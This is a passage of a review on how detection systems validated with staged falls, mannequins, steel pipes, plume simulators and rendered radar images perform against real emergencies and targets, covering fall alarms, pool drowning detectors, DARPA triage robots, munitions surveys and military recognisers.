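Developers often still haven't tested new wearable detectors on real falls. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, another review, found accuracies of up to 100% on simulated falls, but developers had tested most of the devices on healthy volunteers.

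### Staged falls and video of real accidents

Camera-based detectors also do much worse on real accidents. Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025), in *OmniFall*, trained a video model on staged falls and tested it on accidental falls from a public collection of videos. Trained on the largest staged dataset, which had 50 volunteers, the model had an F1 score for detecting falls of 93.0 out of 100 on other volunteers and 52.3 on the accidents. Trained on a smaller staged dataset, it scored 100 on that dataset's test falls and 58.8 on the accidents.

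More varied training data helped:

| Training data | F1 on accidental falls |
|---|---|
| Largest staged dataset | 52.3 |
| Eight staged datasets | 61.2 |
| 12,000 computer-generated clips | 64.2 |
| Staged and generated clips | 65.6 |
| Staged, generated and accident clips | 76.0 |

In the last row, adding only about 80 accident clips improved the score by more than ten points. A few dozen real examples were also very useful for the wearable sensors.

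It is less clear why the generated clips worked slightly better than the staged ones. They showed people of many ages in more than a thousand different environments. Schneider and colleagues also found that the generated clips resembled the accident videos more closely than the staged ones did, probably because many of both were set outdoors. The model may have benefited more from the scenery than from realistic falls. The generated people tended to smile as they fell until the researchers asked for startled or panicked expressions.

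The model had more trouble recognising someone who was already on the floor after a fall. When trained on the largest staged dataset, it scored 90.9 for this on staged videos but 16.6 on real accidents. Even with accident clips in the training data, it reached only 53.6 on the accidents. Actors usually stand up soon after falling, so staged videos contain few examples of someone who stays down. This shortage is serious because a person who can't get up may need help most urgently.

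Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the accident videos are also a proxy for the falls a care home wants to detect. The falls are real, but the researchers chose clips that showed the fall clearly. Many of the clips were filmed outdoors with moving cameras, whereas a care home might have a fixed camera above a bed in a dark room.

Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, tested a fall detector in a Japanese care home for people with Parkinson's disease and related conditions. A ceiling camera used infrared light to measure distance, and software tracked 18 points on the resident's body. Two researchers reviewed all the video from 6,272 hours of monitoring and found 74 falls, of which the system had detected 39 (52.7%).

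The researchers updated the software partway through the study. It detected 16 of 40 falls before the update and 23 of 34 (67.6%) afterwards. Going by the published percentages, false alarms also rose, from about 15 to 32 over similar periods, so some of the improvement may have come from raising more alarms. The residents also differed before and after the update, and only six people fell in the whole study, so one resident's habits could have changed the result considerably.

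### Misses that staging may not explain

The care-home system often failed before it reached the step of classifying a fall. Kamo and colleagues report that it sometimes failed to separate the resident from the rest of the infrared image and sometimes put the body points in the wrong places. The update mainly addressed these problems. Better acting in the training data would not necessarily have fixed them, but a staged test in the same rooms, with the same beds and blankets, might have revealed them.

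Wearable devices have had even worse results outside the laboratory. Palmerini and colleagues cite a device whose manufacturer reported a sensitivity of about 94% on staged falls by 59 people. When 18 people wore it in daily life, it detected 25% of their falls. They also cite a trial in which a pendant worn by 62 nursing-home residents detected 19% of falls.

In the pendant trial described by Aziz and colleagues, the pendant detected 17 of 89 falls over six months and raised 111 false alarms. If all the residents wore it throughout, that is about one false alarm per hundred days of wear, compared with one every two hours for the model trained on real falls in 2020. The pendant may have missed so many falls partly because its makers had set it to avoid false alarms. A pendant also swings differently from a sensor strapped to the waist, and it can't detect a fall if its owner has left it beside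 the bed.

The pendant trial's record of real falls may also be wrong, because it relied on reports by nursing-home staff. In the Japanese care home, staff reported only 21 of the 74 falls that Kamo and colleagues found on video. If reporting in the nursing home was similarly incomplete, some of the 111 "false" alarms could have been real falls. The staff and the pendant could also both have missed many more falls.

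Researchers often confirm a reported fall in wearable recordings by looking for a typical pattern in the sensor signal. Broadley and colleagues warn that this may exclude unusual falls from the test set, which would make a detector look more sensitive than it is. Confirming falls on video avoids much of this problem, but only works where there is a camera.

### Searches for missing people

Drone searches rarely provide enough confirmed cases to calculate a detector's sensitivity. In *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR and The Search for Patricia Wu-Murad* (2023), Manzini and Murphy examined images from the search for an American hiker who disappeared in Japan in April 2023. They found at least 19 published approaches to detecting missing people in drone images, but only three that searchers were known to have used in a real operation. The only success known at the time was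 in 2021, when a Polish program called SARUAV helped rescuers find a lost man with Alzheimer's disease.

Manzini and Murphy trained a standard object detector on HERIDAL, a Croatian collection of aerial photographs in which people pose as if lost or injured. The detector performed about as well as the best published ones on HERIDAL's test images. On images from a real search in Japan, it mistook rocks and tree limbs for people and missed members of the search team.

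Their two main explanations are that the training images were not realistic enough and that existing models could not handle the variety of images a real search produces. The second is especially plausible because the searchers the detector missed were healthy people, like those who posed for HERIDAL, and not real casualties. Different vegetation, cameras or flying heights could have caused the failure, and a rehearsal with volunteers in the same Japanese forest would probably have exposed it.

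In July 2025, by contrast, rescuers in the Italian Alps recovered the body of Nicola Ivaldo, a surgeon who had disappeared on Monviso the previous September. They credited software that had searched about 2,600 drone photographs and picked out a red spot, which turned out to be his helmet.

This success is weak evidence for detectors trained on pictures of people. Software that looks for unusual colours doesn't need to learn what a casualty looks like, and it can find a red helmet whether the wearer is alive or dead. It would be much less useful for finding someone in a green jacket under trees. Successful searches also attract more attention than unsuccessful ones, so a list of known successes can't show how often the software works.

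### Gun-detection cameras in schools

Two incidents involving Omnilert, a company that makes software to detect visible guns in security camera footage, show how hard it can be to trace a failure to training data. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville killed another student and then himself. The software did not raise an alarm for his gun. The school district said this was because he and the weapon had not been close enough to the cameras for an accurate reading. The system later raised an alarm when armed police arrived.

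The later alarm shows that the software could recognise a real gun in that school. Training on more distant guns might have helped if the student's gun was small in the image but still recognisable, but no training footage could have helped if it was out of view or too small to recognise. The district's explanation does not make clear which was the case.

In October 2025, the software mistakenly flagged a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County who was holding a crisp packet. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal did not know this and contacted the school's police officer. Police officers then handcuffed and searched the student.

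More training images of people holding harmless objects might have prevented the false alarm. Developers can collect such images from ordinary school footage without staging a shooting. It is not publicly clear how much of Omnilert's training footage was staged, so neither incident can be blamed on proxy data.

A further staged test could narrow down the cause of the Antioch failure. With the school empty, an officer could stand where the student stood and hold an inert gun the same way, in front of the same cameras. If the software missed that gun too, the fault would lie with the camera positions or the software's range, and with the lack of a test at that spot before the shooting.

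## Acceptance tests that use mannequins and staged casualties

An acceptance test is a trial that a detector must pass before its owner relies on it. Testers usually have to stage the emergency, so whoever writes the test decides what to put in front of the sensor, which responses count as detections, and how many detections are enough.

### A body on the pool floor

Some swimming pools have cameras above or below the water, with software that alerts a lifeguard when someone may be drowning. ISO's *Public swimming pools* (2017), better known as ISO 20380, sets the requirements for these systems. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization.)

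ISO defines a detection as recognising a stationary solid mass, "such as a person or object", that stays fully under water at the bottom of the pool. The alarm must go off within 15 seconds of the mass coming to rest there. The exact delay is built in, and staff cannot change it. To pass, the system must detect at least 80% of the test placements.

The test object is a mannequin. ukactive's *Drowning Detection System Research Project*, by the trade body for British gyms and leisure centres, describes testers placing it on the bottom at points all over the pool and timing each alarm. A mannequin is a good proxy for what ISO defines, because the camera only has to detect a still shape on the floor, but it is a much poorer proxy for drowning. ISO acknowledges that these systems cannot detect every accident, such as those in which people float on or just below the surface. A system that scored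 100% could therefore miss a swimmer who has a fatal heart attack and floats face down.

Two checks cover false alarms. In the first, a competent swimmer stands still for 35 to 40 seconds at each of five places in water up to 1.5 m deep, and the system should not raise an alarm. This check is weak, since a system that wrongly raised an alarm for one such swimmer in three would still pass at all five places about one time in eight. The second check covers ordinary swimming sessions, excluding activities such as aqua-aerobics, and allows an average of no more than five false alarms per pool per day over 30 days.

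Five false alarms a day is about 1,800 a year for a pool that opens every day. Lifeguards might have to respond to more needless alarms than that, because ISO's definition counts an alarm for a sunken object as a correct detection.

The supplier carries out the tests, in the pool where it has installed the system. ukactive wanted independent results, and tested four systems at four pools with money from Sport England, a public body that funds sport. In its version of the ISO test, a detection counted only if the alarm came within two seconds of the system's set delay. The result depended heavily on that margin:

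| Alarms that count as detections | Detection rate across the four pools |
|---|---|
| Within 2 seconds of the set delay | 46% |
| Up to 5 seconds early or 2 seconds late | 73% |
| Up to 5 seconds early or late | At least 80% |
| Any within 30 seconds | 84% |

The systems failed mostly because their alarms came too early. If the set delay is ten seconds, an alarm after seven counts as a miss, even though it gives a lifeguard three more seconds to respond. Some alarms may have been recorded as early because testers had to judge by eye when the mannequin had stopped moving. ukactive suggests allowing earlier alarms, but notes that someone would have to weigh quick detection against false alarms.

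Even with the most generous margin, the systems raised no alarm within half a minute for about one in six mannequin placements. One pool had repeated problems that lowered the average. The systems also did worse in the corners, which the ISO test does not cover, and when the mannequin lay on a slope between the shallow and deep ends.

ukactive then repeated the trials with a smaller, more lifelike mannequin, and with at least ten people swimming. In a quiet pool, the new mannequin made little difference. With swimmers present, detection of the standard mannequin within 30 seconds hardly fell, but detection of the smaller one fell more. A small body may be easier to lose among moving swimmers, in which case a system that passed in an empty pool could be least reliable for a child in a crowded one. ukactive's summary does not separate the effect of size from that of the lifelike features.

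### Before the swimmer sinks

ISO's *Public Swimming Pools* (2026), the draft of a second standard called ISO 20288, covers systems that recognise a swimmer in difficulty before the person comes to rest on the bottom. ISO acknowledges that people behave in many different ways before they drown, and chose three to test:

- Submersion with struggle. The person moves up and down within a space of 2 m, and their head goes under at least three times in 45 seconds, for at least 20 seconds in total.
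- Submersion without struggle. The person goes under and stays there for 30 seconds, drifting less than 4 m.
- Inactivity at the surface. The person floats face down for 45 seconds without apparent movement, drifting less than 2 m.

The third behaviour includes the floating swimmer whom the older standard leaves out.

Testers divide the pool into squares of 4 m by 4 m and stage one behaviour in each. The system must alert staff in at least 80% of all tests and at least 60% of the tests of each behaviour. If a pool has 24 squares and the testers stage each behaviour eight times, the system needs at least 20 detections overall and five for each behaviour, so it could miss three of the eight struggling swimmers and still pass. With so few tests, a system that detects 70% of such events in the long run would pass by luck about one time in nine. ISO recommends an even split between the behaviours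 but requires only one test of each, so a supplier could stage the easiest one in 22 of the 24 squares.

Lifeguards or rescue divers play the swimmer where possible, and testers use a mannequin otherwise. To imitate a struggle, testers tie a rope to the mannequin's ankles, pass it through an anchor on the pool floor, and pull from the side until the head goes under. The mannequin bobs up and down, but it does not beat the water with its arms or throw back its head, which ISO lists as possible signs of a struggle. A detector that only counts how often a head disappears could therefore pass this test, while one that looks for flailing arms might fail it even if it is better at recognising real swimmers in trouble.

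A lifeguard playing a drowning swimmer can flail convincingly but knows that the performance must include three submersions and 20 seconds under water, whereas someone who can't swim may go under twice and not come up again.

The draft allows 15 false notifications a day for each pool, three times as many as the older standard. The definition of "false" again excludes some notifications about swimmers who aren't drowning. A teenager who holds her breath at the bottom for 30 seconds matches the description of submersion without struggle, so a notification about her would count as true. A limit of 15 may be realistic for systems that have to distinguish drowning from play, but false alarms were already a concern in ukactive's survey of over 7,000 lifeguards, both for those who had used detection systems and for those who hadn't.

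### Staged disasters for robots

The DARPA Triage Challenge ranks competing teams instead of approving a product, but it also sets minimum scores for winning prizes. Under DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), drones and ground robots enter a staged disaster where actors and mannequins display injuries, "subject to the limitations of what can be simulated". The robots may not touch anyone, and their operators may not help identify or assess casualties.

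The robots send a report on each casualty. The 2025 event had courses based on an aircraft crash and a night ambush, and its reports covered the casualty's location, severe bleeding, breathing distress, heart and breathing rates, wounds in four parts of the body, and alertness. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition* page, a correct location earned five points, with up to three more for finding the casualty early. A correct answer about severe bleeding earned four points and a wrong one lost two, while a correct heart rate earned one.

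These points make the total a poor guide to how many bleeding casualties a robot would detect. Suppose one in five casualties is bleeding severely. A robot that reports no severe bleeding in anyone gains four points for each of the four casualties without it and loses two for the one with it. It would average 2.8 of the four points available for bleeding, or 70%, without detecting a single case.

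| Team | One run | Other run | Total, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 536 | 192 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 383 | 247 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 | 279 | 546 |
| PRONTO | 321 | 162 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 109 | 278 | 387 |
| Chiron | 176 | 181 | 357 |
| AIR TAGS | 33 | 110 | 143 |

Two further teams, Robotika and TTT, scored 36 and 0. The ranking changed a lot between runs. DART won one run by more than 150 points and came fourth in the other, while UAS-DTU came sixth in the run DART won and second in the other. With only two runs each, it is hard to tell whether some robots suited one scenario better or broke down less often that day. A buyer who had watched only one run could easily have picked a different winner.

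For the final in November 2026, DARPA tested the main tasks separately before combining them. This makes a low score easier to explain, because a robot that can't find people no longer loses points for failing to assess them. In the first of these separate tests, the robots had 15 minutes to find casualties, and DARPA's formula was:

score = 100 × sum of (L − 0.5K) ÷ (C × T)

Here C is the number of casualties and T is the number of five-second intervals in the run. L and K are the casualties found and the false reports made by each interval, and the sum covers all the intervals. (Negative scores become zero.)

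Suppose there are ten casualties. A team that finds six after one minute and never finds the rest scores 56, while a team that finds all ten, but only after ten minutes, scores 33. That ranking may be right if some casualties could bleed to death within minutes. But a team that finds all ten after 6 minutes and 35 seconds also scores 56, so it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether a team missed anyone. DARPA partly deals with this by requiring a team to find at least 60% of the casualties to win a prize for the task.

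Other rules limit what a high score means. DARPA asked teams to distinguish open wounds, closed injuries and burns but combined the three for scoring, so a robot could get full marks for injuries without being able to tell a burn from a broken leg. DARPA also included casualties with different levels of activity, so the actors' healthy pulses should have varied more than at rest. But a team needed correct heart and breathing rates for only three casualties to qualify for the prize.

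Self-funded teams also had little chance to check their robots against more realistic data. DARPA prohibited them from collecting or using human data for the challenge beyond what it provided, because it could not supervise research by teams without a contract. It suggested simulations as one alternative. Teams with DARPA funding could use other human data with approval. The self-funded teams could record at DARPA's workshops, but the casualties there were staged to resemble those at the next event, so their training and test data were likely to have many of the same faults.

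### The 2026 final

RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the $1.5 million grand prize and a smaller prize for vital signs, according to the university's own announcement, *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* (Herschbach, 2026). The team overtook DART, the 2025 leader, but the announcement gives no scores.

UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*, a Polish-language summary of a report by the technology site Ars Technica, states that RoboScout and the medics working with it found every casualty, whereas medics without robots found about half. This is encouraging, and actors are fairly good proxies for real casualties when the task is finding people. The size of the advantage is less certain because DARPA's rules gave the robots ten minutes on the course before the medics entered. If the medics without robots had only the remaining 15 minutes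 of a 25-minute run, some of the difference came from the head start. The head start could be realistic, since drones may well reach a real disaster before an ambulance does.

According to the same summary, the team detected three casualties who seemed stable but were deteriorating from internal bleeding. Because the actors were not really bleeding internally, the robots must have responded to signs that the organisers had arranged, such as confused speech or faster breathing. A real patient may not show those signs at the same stage. Jeremy Pamplin, who runs the challenge for DARPA, pointed out that the teams had trained their models mainly in simulated conditions and still need to check them on data from real trauma patients.

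### Dummies built to match people

Car makers approve mannequins more strictly. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, tests automatic emergency braking with adult and child pedestrian dummies that a moving platform carries across the car's path. The ISO 19206 standards specify such test targets, and Part 2 covers pedestrians.

A car may combine a camera, radar and laser sensors, so the dummy needs more than a human outline. It needs a person's size, posture and clothing for the camera, and legs that swing, because a walking person's legs change the radar signal. The strength of its radar return must stay within limits as the car approaches. Its skin and clothes must also reflect a realistic share of near-infrared light, which laser sensors and some night cameras use. The limits come from measurements of people.

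Qualifying a proxy like this involves several steps:

1. Decide which sensors the detectors use.
2. Measure a varied group of people with those sensors, at the distances and angles that the test will use.
3. Turn the range of human measurements into tolerances.
4. Measure each dummy against the tolerances, and repeat the measurements once cars have hit it a few times.

The pool standards don't specify their mannequins this precisely. The draft of ISO 20288 requires a mannequin "similar to a human being" and gives a rescue dummy as an example. Two laboratories could follow that instruction and buy mannequins that look quite different to a camera, so their results would not be comparable. The Aalborg researchers came closer to the car industry's approach when they compared their doll's temperature with people's, but they had no tolerances based on the human range.

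A qualified dummy matches people only in the measured properties. The near-infrared limits concern reflected light, not body heat, so a dummy at air temperature can meet them and still be useless for testing a thermal camera. Even a dummy that meets the tolerances crosses at a fixed speed, while a pedestrian may hesitate, look up from a phone or turn back.

### Building for the test

Developers who know the test can improve their results without making the detector more likely to work in a real emergency. This can happen even when nobody cheats, because an engineer whose system keeps missing the mannequin will adjust it until it detects the mannequin, and some of the adjustments may suit only that mannequin.

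RoboScout followed the scoring rules closely in its final. DARPA gave 15 bonus points to teams whose robots operated autonomously for at least 60% of a run with medics. RoboScout's robots could operate autonomously, but according to UA.News, its operators steered them by hand for almost 40% of each run, nearly as much as the bonus allowed. This was probably good strategy, but a rescue service would have no reason to divide the work in those proportions.

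Rehearsing with staged casualties makes a win in a staged contest harder to interpret. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes a RoboScout rehearsal with actors in stage blood and two mannequins that appeared to breathe, pulsate and bleed. The team's leader credited field testing with helping it win. Rehearsals like this could teach robots to deal with smoke, wreckage and people calling for help, which would be useful anywhere. The robots could also learn to recognize stage blood, and a contest that uses more stage blood can't show which kind of learning helped them.

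Organisers can also introduce shortcuts that work only in the test. To limit false reports, DARPA's staff wear yellow vests and helmets on the course. A robot that ignored everyone in a yellow vest would do no worse in the test, but at a motorway crash it might ignore an injured road worker. The mannequin check that Hughes and colleagues built for an earlier round has the same weakness.

The usual argument for a fixed test is that it is the fairest way to compare products. If each supplier chose its own mannequin and pool, a buyer could not tell a better detector from an easier test. This is why ISO wants tests that other people can repeat. The argument works best when all the suppliers have had the same opportunity to prepare. If one has tuned its system to the official mannequin and another hasn't, the comparison is misleading even though other people can repeat it.

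Staged tests are also good at exposing serious failures. A camera that can't detect a mannequin on the floor of a clear, empty pool is unlikely to detect a child in a busy one. ukactive's trials found poor detection in corners and on slopes, and one installation with problems, without harming anyone. A failure is usually stronger evidence than a pass because most staged cases are easier than real ones. One exception is a cold mannequin, which is harder for a thermal camera to detect than a real person.

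Changing the mannequin is a direct way to check whether a system has been tuned to it. In a quiet pool, the four systems did about as well with ukactive's new mannequin as with the standard one, so they were probably not relying on details of the standard one. Their performance dropped more when there were swimmers in the pool, which is a reason to test in busy pools as well. This was fairly easy to do, with one swimmer moving the mannequin from place to place while the others swam lengths.

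## Stand-in targets in military detection

Military testers also need proxies, because they can rarely obtain an enemy's missiles or tanks. How far they can trust a proxy depends largely on how well physics explains the sensor's signal. A few measurable properties determine almost all of the signal from a buried shell. A missile's exhaust plume also follows known physics, but is hard to imitate outdoors. A simulator can calculate a vehicle's radar echoes, but it is much less clear which parts of the radar image a trained network uses.

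### Steel pipes for buried shells

Between 1% and 30% of the munitions that armed forces use fail to go off, depending on the type, the fuze and the surroundings. US clearance crews search former military land for the unexploded ones with wheeled metal detectors, and dig where the reading exceeds a threshold.

Before searching a site for buried munitions, a crew traditionally had to pass a "prove-out" on a nearby plot, where testers had buried inert munitions and similar objects at known depths. Project managers often used the share of these objects that the crew found to estimate the share of real munitions it would find. Nelson, Kaye and Andrews (2009), in *Geophysical System Verification (GSV)*, rejected this estimate because few prove-outs, if any, had enough objects for a reliable rate, and because crews could take more care during the test than in the weeks that followed.

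Their replacement, written for a Pentagon environmental technology programme called ESTCP, has two main parts:

- An instrument verification strip is a short line of well-characterised metal objects. The crew passes the detector over it at the start and end of each day and checks the readings against predictions.
- Blind seeds are similar objects buried across the work site, in places unknown to the crew and the analysts. Each crew should cross at least one a day on average.

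The stand-in targets are usually lengths of ordinary steel pipe, in three sizes that cost about $2, $9 and $30 in 2009. Pipe made to one specification is the same everywhere, while inert shells, though they seem more realistic, vary more. A 60 mm mortar round, for example, comes in many versions that produce different signals. An inert shell left behind by mistake would also alarm whoever found it.

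A pipe can replace a shell because of how the detector works. The EM61-MK2, the most widely used model at the time, sends pulses of current through a coil. Each pulse creates a magnetic field. When the field switches off, it induces currents in nearby metal, and the detector measures the weaker field from those currents as they die away. Nelson, Bell and colleagues (2009), in *EM61-MK2 Response of Three Munitions Surrogates*, model the signal S at time t, in slightly simplified form, as:

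S(t) = A × C_R · B(t) C_T

Here C_T is the strength and direction of the coil's field at the object, C_R is the receiving coil's sensitivity at that point, and A is a constant for the instrument. B describes how strongly the metal responds in each direction. It depends on the object and its orientation, but not on its location. A pipe and a shell with the same B therefore produce the same signal in the same position, even if they look different, as long as they are not too close to the coil. For a roughly cylindrical object, B reduces to two curves over time, one for the response along its length and one for the response across it.

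The researchers measured B for each pipe with an array of 25 coils and used it to predict the readings of an EM61-MK2. They then wheeled an EM61-MK2 over each pipe in 9 to 12 positions, and the predictions fitted the readings well.

A buried target's angle and depth greatly affect the detector's reading. A small pipe buried 20 cm down should give about 63 millivolts if it is upright, but only 5.8 if it lies flat across the detector's path. If the flat pipe is 5 cm shallower than the records show, the reading rises to 8.1 millivolts, and if it is 5 cm deeper, the reading falls to 4.2. A calculator from SERDP-ESTCP, the Pentagon's environmental research programmes, gives the signal for the best and worst angles at each depth, so a crew knows the range to expect.

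Reliable detection generally needs a signal three to five times the background noise, which crews measure beside the strip. In one example, the noise was 0.35 millivolts, and a 37 mm projectile buried 26 cm down was clearly visible. A 20 mm projectile at the same depth produced a peak of 0.75 millivolts, which looked like the other fluctuations.

The same calculations can set the detection threshold. At the former Camp Sibert in Alabama, a team set it at the smallest signal they expected from a 4.2-inch mortar round at the greatest depth of interest, and missed none of the rounds. Developers of fall alarms had no such equation, so they set their thresholds from staged falls and missed many of the softer real falls.

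Nelson and colleagues recommend burying the seeds where the sensor should find every one, so that a single miss points to a fault, such as a navigation error or an analyst's oversight. They do not use the seeds to estimate a detection rate. A crew that finds all 60 pipes is evidently working properly, but it might still miss shells near the limit of the detector's range.

The small pipe used as a stand-in for a 37 mm projectile worked well with the EM61-MK2, which takes its last reading just over a millisecond after each pulse. Newer sensors measure for longer, and according to a 2015 addendum to the report, the pipe's response fades much faster than the projectile's after the first millisecond. At the former Camp Beale in California, the pipes were harder to classify than the smallest munition of interest, so finding every pipe meant digging up a lot of scrap. ESTCP switched to pipe with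 thicker walls, which matches the projectile much better. No common pipe matched a 20 mm projectile, but a two-inch bolt did.

Magnetometers, the other common sensor, can show a different mismatch because a steel pipe may keep some permanent magnetism from the factory, which the predictions leave out. Testers can check for this magnetism by turning the pipe end to end and seeing whether the reading changes.

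A crew also can't use physics to work out what is in the ground. If diggers find smaller or deeper munitions than the planners expected, the strip is still a good check of the sensor, but the threshold may be too high for those munitions. Nelson and colleagues also exclude "black boxes" (devices whose workings are undisclosed or poorly documented) from their method, because nobody can predict what they should read. A trained neural network's output is similarly hard to predict, even when its code is public.

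### Missile plumes

Many military aircraft carry sensors that detect the ultraviolet or infrared light of an approaching missile's exhaust. Testers can't fire live missiles at a crewed aircraft, but at White Sands in New Mexico they can fire them at a target hung from a cable strung between mountains. The motor, smoke and flight are real, but each test is expensive. Even if a sensor detects all of 12 missiles, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 78%.

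Plume simulators are lamps or burners, often mounted on a vehicle, that imitate a missile's changing brightness while a crewed aircraft flies past. Testers can run them dozens of times a day, over different ground, with the complete warning and countermeasure system switched on.

In empty space, brightness falls with the square of distance, so a simulator 1 km from the aircraft would need only a sixteenth of a real plume's output to represent a missile 4 km away. Air absorbs some wavelengths more than others, and light from a real plume at 4 km crosses four times as much air as light from the simulator, so its colour changes more. A sensor that compares two infrared bands might therefore reject a simulator that has the right total brightness but the wrong balance between the bands.

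A simulator also appears to move differently from a real missile. A missile on a collision course stays at nearly the same bearing as it approaches, while a parked simulator slides backwards across the view of a passing aircraft. Warning software may use this difference to ignore fires and factory chimneys on the ground. A miss in such a test could therefore result from the simulator's apparent motion, and a detection could result from a lamp that is steadier or easier to see than a real plume.

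Live firings are the obvious way to check the simulators. The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has described in its annual reports instruments that record plumes during live firings, partly so that developers can model the plumes better. In its 2016 guidance on simulations, the office asked testers to compare them with live data across the conditions of intended use, which is more demanding than showing agreement at one convenient distance.

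Testers can make that comparison only for missiles they have obtained and fired. For a newer foreign missile, they may have to estimate the plume from intelligence or from a similar motor. In its annual reports in the 2010s, DOT&E also complained repeatedly about missing surrogates for other threats, including stealthy modern fighters, some supersonic anti-ship missiles and enemy torpedoes. A test without a suitable surrogate has a support gap, and repeating the test with older targets does not close it.

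### Rendered vehicles in radar images

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects along its path. It works at night and through cloud, and metal vehicles show up brightly. Their appearance changes so much with viewing angle that recognition software needs images from all around each vehicle, preferably with its hatches open and closed and its fuel tanks on and off. Collecting that many images with an airborne radar is expensive, and the main public collection, MSTAR, is more than 20 years old.

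Simulators can instead calculate the echoes from a computer model of the vehicle. The US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE in 2019 to study how simulated images differ from measured ones. It contains 1,345 pairs of images covering ten kinds of vehicle. Each pair has a measured image from MSTAR and a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle.

*The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes how the dataset's makers matched the simulated vehicles to the real ones. They used photographs from the original radar flights to position each model's doors, hatches and equipment correctly. The radar's wavelength is about 3 cm, so even a small hatch in the wrong place can alter the image. They also copied the radar's settings. The main remaining differences were that the rendered ground was flat and empty and the rendered vehicles had no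 dents or dirt. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) adds that the graininess and brightness of the background differ noticeably between the simulated and real images.

SAMPLE's measured and simulated images match in angle, vehicle and hatches, which makes it a kind of paired trial in which any remaining drop in accuracy comes mostly from the simulation. Networks trained on measured images from one elevation and tested at a similar one classified the ten vehicles almost perfectly. A network trained only on renderings was far less accurate on measured images.

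The near-perfect score may overstate how well the networks recognise vehicles, though. MSTAR's usual training and test images mostly show the same individual vehicles parked in the same places, so a network can learn to recognise the ground as well as the vehicle. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) also notes that SAMPLE's makers shifted each measured image so that the vehicle was centred exactly as in its matching rendering, which would be difficult without the matching pair.

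Researchers soon recovered most of the lost accuracy. *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) combined several existing techniques for helping networks cope with unfamiliar data, and reached almost 95% accuracy on measured images after training on renderings alone. Later work usually tests on 539 images, so 95% accuracy means about 27 mistakes.

In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) report that those techniques reached only 66% in a slightly less favourable setting. SAMPLE covers 70 of the 360 degrees around a vehicle and leaves out the direct front, side and rear views, which may be the hardest. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) also objects that enemy vehicles may differ a lot from the models used in training. An analyst won't have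 a photograph showing which hatches were open on an enemy vehicle.

The following results, all cited or reported by Camus and colleagues, come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little:

| Training method | Needs measured images | Accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, simulated images | No | 65% |
| Simulated images refined by a residual network | Yes | 55% |
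| Simulated images refined by a generative adversarial network | Yes | Almost 95% |
| Techniques from 2021, on SAMPLE | No | Almost 95% |
| Same techniques, less favourable setting | No | 66% |
| Simulated images with physics-based variation, on MSTAR | No | Almost 71% |
| Salsa simulator, on MSTAR | No | 86% |
| Salsa with 30 variants of the ground, on MSTAR | No | 87% |

The generative network in the third row learns to make simulated images look like measured ones, but it can't do this for kinds of vehicle that weren't in its training data. Developers therefore can't use it for new enemy vehicles, where they would most want it.

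The last two rows best show what renderings can do without inside knowledge of the test vehicles. Camus and colleagues used one ordinary 3D model from the internet for each vehicle, gave its parts generic materials, and adjusted nothing to resemble the test vehicles. They then randomly varied the background, sensor noise, resolution and vehicle position, a form of domain randomisation. They also trained the networks on images with small distortions chosen to confuse them.

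Their simulator, Salsa, produced 21,600 images in under ten minutes on one graphics card. This speed let them study how the ground beneath the vehicle affects the image. Radar waves bounce between the two, and the pattern depends on how rough the surface is. Training without the right variation in the ground could lower accuracy by more than 4%. The researchers rendered every image with 30 different surfaces, producing 648,000 images in less than four hours, and training on this larger set gave the score of 87%. That is only a point above the best-known figure for the smaller set, but a developer who uses all 30 surfaces doesn't have to guess what kind of ground an enemy vehicle will be on.

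Most of the team works for Scalian, a French company that develops radar simulators for the defence ministry, so an independent repeat would be useful. The test was also easier than real use because every vehicle belonged to one of the ten known kinds, while a battlefield also has tractors, wrecks and unfamiliar trucks. Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio extended the dataset in *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, partly to test whether recognisers can handle vehicles outside their list of known kinds.

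The measured images in MSTAR are themselves proxies. An aircraft imaged the stationary vehicles by radar, and nobody was trying to hide them.

### When the opponent changes the input

Unlike buried shells, soldiers change their behavior in response to better detectors. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre recounts a DARPA trial in which a detector trained on walking Marines missed Marines who approached it by somersaulting, hiding under a cardboard box or disguising themselves as a fir tree.

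Civilian conditions also change, as the Aalborg cameras showed between winter and summer, but a military opponent can deliberately create the conditions in which a detector fails. A detector that finds every vehicle in 19 of 20 equally common conditions and none in the twentieth has an average sensitivity of 95%. That average is a fair forecast if the twentieth condition is a particular kind of fog. But if it is a particular camouflage net, an opponent who discovers the weakness can put the net on every vehicle and reduce sensitivity to zero, so even a perfectly conducted test would be a poor guide to the detector's performance.

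Decoys cause a different problem because they make a target-like appearance weaker evidence of a real target. If a detector reports 90% of tanks but also reports 80% of decoys as tanks, and an opponent puts out three decoys for each tank, about 73% of its reports will be decoys. The detector still finds 90% of the tanks, so a test containing only tanks would not reveal the problem.

Opponents can also use simulated images. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) studies whether distortions developed on simulated images also fool networks that classify measured ones. An opponent has an advantage here because it can measure its own vehicles in as much detail as it likes, while the recogniser's developer may have to use a model of them from the internet.

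An opponent has to discover a detector's weakness before exploiting it, often without access to the detector, and exploiting it may bring disadvantages. Marines who somersault across a field are slow and can't easily fire back, and a tank covered in netting and foliage is harder to operate. A missile maker can change the propellant to dim the plume, but the missile may lose range. A detector that forces an opponent to accept such disadvantages is useful even if its sensitivity falls.

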